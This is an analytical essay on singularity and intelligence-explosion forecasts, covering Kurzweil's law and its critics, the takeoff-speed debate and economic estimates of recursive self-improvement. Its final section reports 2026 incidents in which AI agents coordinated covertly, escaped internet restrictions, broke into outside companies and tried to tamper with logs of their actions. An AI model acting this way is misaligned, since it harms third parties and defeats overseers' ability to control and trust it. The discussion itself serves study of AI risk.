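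In Kurzweil's second derivation, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power and to spending on computers, and spending rises exponentially by itself. (The 2001 essay gives the wrong solution, which works out as $e^{Ct^2}$ and grows much more slowly than a double exponential. The appendix corrects it.) Sandberg asks why spending should rise independently of knowledge. If better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy spends more on computers, the equations reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's model stays finite because it omits this feedback, which his own theory suggests should exist.

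Kurzweil excluded infinity for a physical reason, writing in the appendix that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine "given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". This is a good argument against a literal infinity, but it applies equally to a double exponential that continues for long. By 2122, his formula gives more calculations per second for $1,000 than there are atoms in the observable universe. Kurzweil accepted that physical limits would matter within a couple of centuries, so he claimed only that the curve would hold long enough.

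The historian Michael Bess objects to the same feature in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. Kurzweil had said that the twentieth century contained only 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, that the next 20 years' worth would take 14 years, and that the same amount again would take seven. Bess thinks this sequence becomes absurd if continued. If each interval were half the one before, that would happen very soon, because all the intervals would be over by 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals last roughly 13, 7, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years, and they shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, much like the slower schedule in the discussion of Ord's theorem. A greater difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure "a year of progress", so nobody can check whether any interval was the right length.

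The writer Kevin Kelly made a related complaint in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", arguing that every point on an exponential curve looks the same. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and not a point of infinity. But an event horizon has a definite location, and the equation doesn't provide one, so Kurzweil had to get his date from somewhere else.

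### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil put the computing power of the whole human race at $10^{26}$ calculations a second, the equivalent of ten billion brains, using a rounder figure for the brain than in 2001. He reasoned that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. The world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so a single year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He chose this as the moment of profound change he called the Singularity.

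He did not explain why it should be a billion. The table keeps his formula and his trillion dollars and changes only the threshold.

| Capacity of one year's new computers | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal to all human brains | 2026 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2034 |
| A billion times as much | 2049 |
| A trillion times as much | 2055 |

The formula gives 2049, slightly later than the book's 2045. All four thresholds are equally defensible, though the first is more plausibly a turning point than the third.

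The meaning of the date has also shifted. The book defines the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, a definition that *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* finds vaguer than earlier ones. In a later statement in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects people to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045 through merging with machines. In interviews about his 2024 book, he kept the date but lowered the forecast to a millionfold increase.

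### The countdown chart and Modis

The computing chart covers one century. To show that the law was much older, Kurzweil drew another chart, "Countdown to Singularity", with milestones ranging from the origin of life to the personal computer, including the first mammals, human beings, farming and writing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps of billions of years at one end and about a decade at the other.

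We should expect a straight line even if nothing has accelerated. People remember recent events in much more detail than distant ones, so a list of milestones will include the telephone and the computer but only one or two events from a whole geological era. If the gap between remembered events is always about half their distance from the present, the points form a straight line. Sandberg mentions this bias and adds that it is easy to pick events that fit one's expectations, consciously or not.

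A second problem is that the axis measures time before the present, so the milestones always converge on the date when somebody draws the chart. A historian who made one in 1900, with the steam engine, the telegraph and the telephone as the latest milestones, would have seen the milestones converge on that year.

Kurzweil tried to correct for the bias by combining 15 lists from different authors. One was by Theodore Modis, a physicist who studied growth curves and became Kurzweil's most persistent critic. Modis had assembled 28 turning points from various sources and estimated how much each had added to the complexity of the world, assuming that an event adds more complexity the sooner the next one follows. He found that a logistic curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up. The pace of change would then be near its peak, and future milestones would come further and further apart.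 Kurzweil plotted the same events but concluded that the rate of progress was doubling every decade.

Modis objected in 2006 that the lists on Kurzweil's chart weren't independent. This is a serious flaw, since lists that share sources will agree whether or not they are right. But Modis's own data have the same flaw and are also subject to the bias of memory. His rule for measuring complexity also makes recent events count as important simply because they are close together.

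This evidence cannot easily settle the two men's disagreement, because their curves start out so alike. Kurzweil said they disagreed only about how long the S-curves would take to level off. Similar exercises have produced very different answers. Sandberg lists one by Gerald Hawkins that converges on 2053 from five data points, one based on economic crises that gives about 2080, and a study of discoveries in physics that puts the midpoint of progress in 1925.

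Modis's forecasts were not obviously better. Fisher and Severini report that in 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now around 92%. Internet use was an easy case for an S-curve because a percentage can't exceed 100, while nobody knows what the ceiling for complexity would be.

### Allen's complexity brake

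The most prominent attack on the 2045 date was "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *Technology Review* in October 2011 by Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research. Their criticism focused on software, which Kurzweil had expected to get mainly by copying the brain.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out Kurzweil's case with page references. He believed that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that the amount of brain data was doubling about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. He also expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to scan the brain from inside by about 2030.

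Allen and Greaves replied that understanding doesn't grow like data. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation, so the brain gets harder to understand as people learn more about it. They called this the "complexity brake". As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs the full argument, human-level software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought none of these was likely by 2045.

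A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen seemed not to have read the book, since he cited only the 2001 essay. He mainly answered that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because the genome contains it. He estimated that the genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and that the brain's design takes up perhaps a hundred million, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. Large regions of the brain must therefore repeat the same patterns. He also pointed out that software improves. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving one standard planning problem. Better hardware accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

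The argument from the genome limits how much information a designer would need, but it doesn't show that anyone can find or use that information. The genome directs cells to grow a brain, which then learns for years, and only someone who understands how cells use these instructions can make sense of them. Biologists have had the genome since the early 2000s but cannot derive a brain circuit from it. Kurzweil's figures on algorithms were a better reply, though they came from one planning problem, which is weak evidence about intelligence.

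Fifteen years later, Allen looks right about the brain. Scanners outside the skull still combine thousands of neurons into each point. If their resolution had doubled every year since 2005, it would now be about two million times higher. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

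The complexity brake did much less to slow AI, because engineers built systems from scratch. Language models use the general idea of a neural network from biology, but very little else from it. Allen had listed this approach but thought it unlikely to work in time, while Kurzweil had considered the brain the most compelling place to look. Neither expected people who understood the brain so poorly to build software this capable.

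### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil's first book correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. The 1999 book is a better test because it contains long lists of forecasts for particular years. In 2010 he scored 147 of its forecasts for 2009 and rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. By his count, 86% were right or nearly right.

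Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to score Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 independently and published the results in 2013. The volunteers rated 42% as true or mostly true, and close to half as false or mostly false. In 2020, a second group scored his forecasts for 2019 in the same way and judged more than half to be outright false.

Many of the forecasts are vague, which explains part of the difference between the scores for 2009. If Kurzweil wrote that people would use some device, he could count the forecast as correct because the device was on sale, while another reader would expect it to be common. Other forecasts are easier to judge. He was right that portable computers and wireless connections would spread. But he expected most text to be dictated by 2009, and he expected the economy to grow continuously over the preceding decade, which ended in the worst recession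 since the 1930s. In a separate forecast, Kurzweil expected computers to have "disappeared" by 2009, with glasses and contact lenses projecting images directly onto the retina. For 2019, he expected automated driving systems on nearly all roads.

A score of 42% may still be good, but nobody can tell how much skill it took without knowing how well other informed people would have done on the same questions. The fall in accuracy from 2009 to 2019 is more informative. Kurzweil had argued that people expect too much in the short term and too little in the long term because they fail to think exponentially. His own forecasts erred in the other direction. Most of the failures were things he expected too soon, and his longer forecasts did worse. He was usually better at predicting what computers could do than how quickly people would adopt the technology.

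### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Turing had proposed that a machine counts as thinking if a judge can't tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Under the rules of the bet, three judges each interview the machine and three humans for two hours apiece, and the machine has to fool at least two judges.

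Machines are close to this, if they haven't reached it. In a 2025 study, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk to a person and a computer at the same time and say which was which. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. But those conversations lasted five minutes. Two hours with an expert looking for mistakes is much harder, and nobody has yet run the test that would settle the bet.

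Kurzweil has also made a far stronger claim, which *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, that by 2029 an AI will do "everything that any human being can do". AI systems now match or beat experts at many kinds of mathematics and programming, but they still fail at some long projects that people manage, and no robot can do the work of a plumber or a nurse. With a little over three years left, the forecast is much more plausible than it seemed in 1999 or even in 2019, but it could easily fail on physical work alone.

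Even if Kurzweil's prediction comes true, it won't do much to confirm his law. He expected cheap hardware and software modelled on the brain, but a few companies spent enormous sums instead. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the largest AI models had been growing four- or fivefold a year. Chips whose price halves every two and a half years would account for growth of only about a third a year, and most of the rest came from larger budgets and longer training. The second step of his law allowed for this, since he expected people to spend more on computing as it became more useful. But spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, and if it slows, progress will too, unless better algorithms or machines that do research make up the difference.

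### Inevitability as a philosophy of history

Kurzweil called the singularity humanity's destiny. In his 2005 book, he extended the law backwards to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forwards to a time when intelligence saturates the universe. Fisher and Severini argue that such a claim depends more on a philosophy of history than on any technical fact. Measurements of chips cannot show that the universe has a purpose or that a past pattern must continue.

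They divide the people who expect AI to transform society into a strong group, which includes Kurzweil and considers this inevitable, and a weak group, which considers it probable. They also divide sceptics into strong and weak. Modis is a weak sceptic because he shares Kurzweil's belief that one curve can describe all of history and disputes only which curve it is. A strong sceptic doubts that anyone can make useful forecasts about technology over such long periods. They also think the whole dispute depends on three questions that scientific proof can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead it is reasonable to forecast, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall.

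This is convincing about inevitability, because Kurzweil's law goes beyond his data in moving from "each technology has had a successor" to "each technology must have one." It is less convincing as an account of the whole dispute, parts of which can be tested. For example, the amount of computing a dollar buys was clearly not doubling in less than a year by 2025. His dated forecasts can also be checked, and some versions of the 2029 claim will be testable too. Even the third question is partly empirical, since economists can measure how much research each improvement takes.

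Fisher and Severini also find the belief in writers who avoid Kurzweil's cosmic language. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the coming change unstoppable. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gives ordinary causes such as demand and falling costs, but he too treats exponential growth as certain. Fisher and Severini warn that such confidence encourages companies and governments to try to be first. The confidence then helps produce the competition that Vinge and Drexler gave as the reason nobody could stop.

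## From singularity to takeoff: the dispute over speed, 2008–2026

Kurzweil's critics mostly attacked his predicted date. In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, argued instead about what would happen once machines could do research. Both expected machines to surpass people eventually, but they disagreed about whether one project could go from unremarkable to all-powerful within weeks, before its rivals could catch up. Writers now call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level "takeoff", and much of the argument since 2008 has been about its speed.

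### Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can undercut almost every industry in the world. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and occasionally a set of them improves unusually fast, but such bursts usually run out. By his count, at most three in history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

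Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a small group could pull ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, this group should have done so. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community.

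In an article for *IEEE Spectrum* that year, Hanson suggested that another jump like those to farming and industry could have the world economy doubling within weeks or months. But he expected many people to share in the gains. He wrote that the best competitor's lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if firms need one another's products or can copy one another's ideas. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

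Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. The computer mouse made Engelbart's engineers somewhat more productive, but it didn't change their brains, which did nearly all the inventing. An AI that redesigns itself improves the part that does the inventing. Yudkowsky's best evidence came from evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet people have reached the moon. He saw no reason why small changes in design should stop having large effects at the human level.

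He also compared AI research to the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As long as each fission set off, on average, slightly less than one further fission, the reaction died away. Once the average was slightly above one, the reaction doubled every two minutes, although the physicists had only added a little more of the same material. The analogy shows how a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, but it can't show whether AI has such a threshold or where it would lie.

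So far, the industry looks more like Hanson's picture. Several companies have systems of similar ability and copy one another's ideas within months. Hanson also expected intelligence to require a vast amount of knowledge, and language models learn from enormous quantities of text. But they extract that knowledge with a general learning method, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's defence of Cyc, Lenat's project to enter knowledge by hand. The main disagreement is still open because it concerns a research loop that runs without people, which nobody has built.

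### Chalmers's premises and Bostrom's ratio

In 2010 David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a set of premises that critics could accept or reject separately. He used "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one above that level, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
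3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++. He allowed "before long" to mean centuries and "soon after" to mean decades, so someone who rejects Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks can still accept the conclusion. He also added "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater could be a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to prevent the outcome, so the argument allows that people could prevent it.

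The third premise is the hardest to defend. Chalmers argued for it with his proportionality thesis, which holds that if intelligence rises by some percentage, the ability to design intelligent machines rises by at least the same percentage. The thesis supplies the step Good left out, which is that gains do not shrink from one round to the next. But Chalmers offered it as a plausible assumption and had no measurements to support it.

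In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom tried to separate the forces that set the speed. He wrote that intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Optimisation power, $O$, is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance, $R$, is how hard the system is to improve. If the machine does all the work, $O$ is proportional to its intelligence, $I$. In that case, growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, growth follows the hyperbola from the first section. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine improves by the same amount every year.

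Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level because, for example, a machine that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb a library. He considered a takeoff lasting minutes to days, or months to years, more likely than one lasting decades. A very fast takeoff could give the leading project a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world.

The ratio helps organise the question, but it can't settle it. Recalcitrance is effort divided by progress, so the equation fits any history. It becomes testable only when someone measures effort and progress separately and finds how their relationship changes.

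### Christiano's four-year doubling

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a test to distinguish slow takeoff from fast. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

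He expected a slow takeoff, because before anyone builds a machine that does a job superbly, someone will probably build one that does it slightly worse, and companies will already be using it. The money they make will attract more investment, and researchers will find the easy improvements early. By the time the superb machine arrives, the world will have changed a great deal, and the machine will be only somewhat better than its competitors.

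Christiano also had a good answer to the chimpanzee comparison. Evolution was hardly selecting for the ability to build technology, so a small change that happened to produce this ability could have huge effects. AI companies try to make their systems useful from the start, so they are less likely to overlook such a change. His answer is weaker for abilities that companies don't know how to measure.

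Christiano thinks AI would transform the world sooner in a "slow" takeoff, because weaker machines would start doing so before the strongest ones exist. His test relies on economic output, so it could miss rapid progress if a company used its best systems mainly for its own research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate the "narrow" abilities that help with AI research from the "broad" ones that raise output. Recursive self-improvement needs only the narrow abilities, so AI research could speed up sharply while the economy barely changes. Cunningham's group consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything, so a four-year doubling might not come first.

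### The economists' threshold

The economic models replace recalcitrance with quantities that people can try to measure. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^\lambda A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. $L$ is research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much additional researchers help, and is below 1 if they get in one another's way. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed and $\beta$ is above zero, the percentage growth of $A$ falls as $A$ rises.

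Now suppose that machines do all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power $C$ multiplied by its efficiency, so $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing by $A$ gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^\lambda A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Even if the number of chips stays fixed, growth speeds up when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Economists usually express this as $r = \lambda/\beta$, with the threshold at $r = 1$. (This is not the exponent $r$ of the first section, which here would be $1 + \lambda - \beta$, but both exceed 1 when $\lambda > \beta$.) Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour, since it only multiplies workers of the same ability. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because machines could also work on making themselves cleverer.

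Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate both sides of the threshold between a fizzle and an explosion with machines that write research papers. At first, one machine writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two machines. Each further doubling requires more papers than the last, three times as many in the fizzle and one and a half times as many in the explosion.

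| Doubling | Machines at work | Papers needed, fizzle | Months | Papers needed, explosion | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the fizzle, $r$ is about 0.6. The difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the explosion, $r$ is about 1.7, each doubling takes 25% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months.

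Software can improve dramatically even if progress fizzles. If the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson think that rate is roughly comparable to the recent pace of progress, counting gains from better and more numerous chips, but the machines would already be as good as human researchers at the start. If $r$ is 3 instead, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Whether $r$ is above the threshold therefore determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but not whether the first year is safe.

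To estimate $r$, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition program fell to an eighteenth, halving every 15 months. They estimated that AI software in general now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and concluded that progress had probably outpaced the growth in research effort, which would put $r$ above 1.

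Later estimates agree, though not firmly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes a fizzle. They measured labour by counting published researchers, which misses people in neighbouring fields and anyone whose employer keeps their work secret. They think experiments would be more useful than further study of the same data.

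In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculated in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* how fast progress could become if these estimates hold. The paper has 22 authors, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They averaged across the three fields to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

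The value of $\lambda$ is suspect because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, while Ord and most economists assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. A likely reason is that companies were buying far more chips while they were hiring, and the chips produced some of the progress. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that this would make $r$ look too high. If $\lambda$ were 1 and $r$ stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, but if $r$ is actually below 1, it would never happen.

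### Thorstad and Nordhaus

The philosopher David Thorstad disputed an earlier step in the argument. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), he called it an extraordinary claim that intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate, and argued that Chalmers and Bostrom had given far too little evidence for it. He doubted the claim because good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He also noted that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

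That last point depends on how progress is measured, as Good's argument did. Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line as computers got exponentially faster, but the rating scale is itself logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Weather forecasting is a better example for Thorstad, because forecasts have become useful about one day further ahead per decade, and days are not a logarithmic scale. The estimates of $r$ are supposed to settle, roughly, whether AI research resembles chess or weather forecasting. They are the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for, but they are too uncertain to support an extraordinary claim by themselves.

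In his study "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", which first appeared in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in national statistics. He reasoned that growth can take off if computers and software can replace workers easily enough. In that case, owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income, computers and software should make up a growing share of capital, and productivity growth should be rising. Most of his tests were negative. Where a trend did fit the prediction, it was so slow that any singularity would be many decades away.

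More recent surveys have found similar results. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is good evidence that no economic singularity was under way. But national statistics are a poor early warning of a narrow acceleration, which could happen inside a few companies before it visibly affected income or productivity.

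### Whether chips hold back the researchers

In the equation $L = CA$, thinking is the only input to research. But AI researchers also need chips, because they test their ideas by training models. If a laboratory can run 100 large experiments a month and every idea needs one, a million automated researchers will still test only 100 ideas a month. More researchers help only if they can reduce the need for large experiments, for example by choosing them better or learning the same thing from smaller ones.

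Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and researchers' labour can replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. They used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms responded by shifting heavily towards computing, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. More labour can make up for a lack of chips if $\sigma$ is above 1. If it is below 1, chips eventually hold research back however many researchers there are, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

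They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. When they counted the total amount, $\sigma$ was 2.58 and an explosion was possible. Because larger models require larger tests, they also counted how many experiments a firm could run at nearly the size of its largest models. By that measure $\sigma$ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and extra labour was useless without extra experiments.

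The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm always spent a third as much on research as on training. As they acknowledge, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the data can hardly show what happens when that number changes. Epoch AI later estimated, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Whitfill and Wu therefore identified the right question but left it almost entirely unanswered.

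There is a related problem with existing software improvements. Some of them help only very large models, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips may be unable to use the next one. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used in training. If $T$ is stuck at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to a million adds nothing. In a world like this, automated researchers would quickly invent algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

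Tasks that only people can do are another limit. Suppose machines do 95% of the tasks instantly and all the people move to the remaining 5%. Those tasks then get 20 times as much human effort as before, so if every task is essential, research can go at most about 20 times faster. Running more copies of the same machine doesn't raise that limit, but a more capable machine that reduces the human share to 1% raises it to about 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) builds a model around this difference, with separate measures for how much new technology cheapens machine labour and how quickly it shrinks the human-only share. The model leaves out bottlenecks in chips for experiments and training.

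Training also takes time. The largest runs can last three months or more, which sets a minimum on what Ord calls the generation time unless companies find ways to improve a model without retraining it. Chan and colleagues list several such methods but do not know how much these methods can achieve.

### What the companies measured in 2026

The dispute has data from inside the laboratories for the first time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" rose from about 1% in March to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes by itself under only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress.

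The two findings are compatible. If machines did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, so progress would be only 1.35 times as fast. Machines also help with the work that people lead, which would raise the figure, but waiting for chips and training runs would lower it. The share of work that is automated is therefore a poor measure of speed until it gets close to 100%. By the same calculation, automating 90% of the work would make progress ten times as fast.

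Other measures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers reported in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and an experiment in early 2025 found that experienced programmers were slower with AI. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of what to do next in research with those of its employees. Its best model won 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Yet the leading models still did badly on difficult debugging problems.

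Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to check whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Doubling the efficiency of AI software has raised the index by about 4.5 points.
2. Software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so $r$ is about 1 and each doubling needs twice as much research effort as the last.
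3. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double the productivity of research, which works out at roughly 15% per point.

The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if research productivity rose fourfold over that period, which the economists consider an overestimate, it grew only about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise productivity by about half, but it would have to double productivity for progress to accelerate under its own power. The economists concluded that this was not yet happening, but that the feedback loop was probably getting stronger, because recent models help with research much more than earlier ones did.

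This is the most useful calculation in the dispute so far because it shows which numbers would change its answer, and a newer estimate of one of them could already do so. Cunningham's group took threefold annual growth in software efficiency from a 2024 study, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. If the 2026 estimate is right and research effort still grew threefold, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculated. But research effort has probably also been growing faster. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the companies' spending figures, outsiders can't tell which correction is larger.

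Chan and colleagues are more alarmed by the same evidence. They accept that AI's gains had not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it and that AI could be doing months-long research projects by mid-2028. They estimate that if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, one leading company already has enough chips for the equivalent of at least two million top researchers. They argue that an explosion is a serious enough possibility to prepare for, since preparations may take longer than the explosion itself, but they do not claim that it is likely by any particular date.

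The definitions also differ, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Chan's group define an intelligence explosion as years of progress happening in months or less. Cunningham's group reserve the term for ability that becomes infinite at a finite date. A long burst that made AI research ten times faster and then faded would meet the first definition but not the second.

### The pauses of 2026

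In the summer of 2026, two of the leading companies held back, although Vinge had argued that competition would defeat any attempt to do so. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were supposed to be working separately on tests of their hacking skills. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

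OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during its tests, stopped external hacking tests and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. The company announced a much wider pause, covering training, testing and any tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its next model.

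These events refute the simplest version of the claim that nobody can stop. But a company whose systems attack other companies has its own reasons to pause, because it could face lawsuits and lose customers. The competition argument is strongest for a system that works well for its owner and is dangerous to everyone else, and none of the pauses involved such a system. Rivals also carried on, with Anthropic releasing a new model on 22 September and Google announcing one on the 30th.

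Anthropic's own policy shows how strong the pressure is. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing outside evaluators inside each company, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

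The US government declined to impose a slowdown. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to stifle AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither country agreed to limit AI development.

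Local opponents of data centres have had more success. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion in the past three years. The cancellations matter if progress in AI depends on a growing supply of chips, though they don't amount to a policy on AI and companies can build elsewhere.

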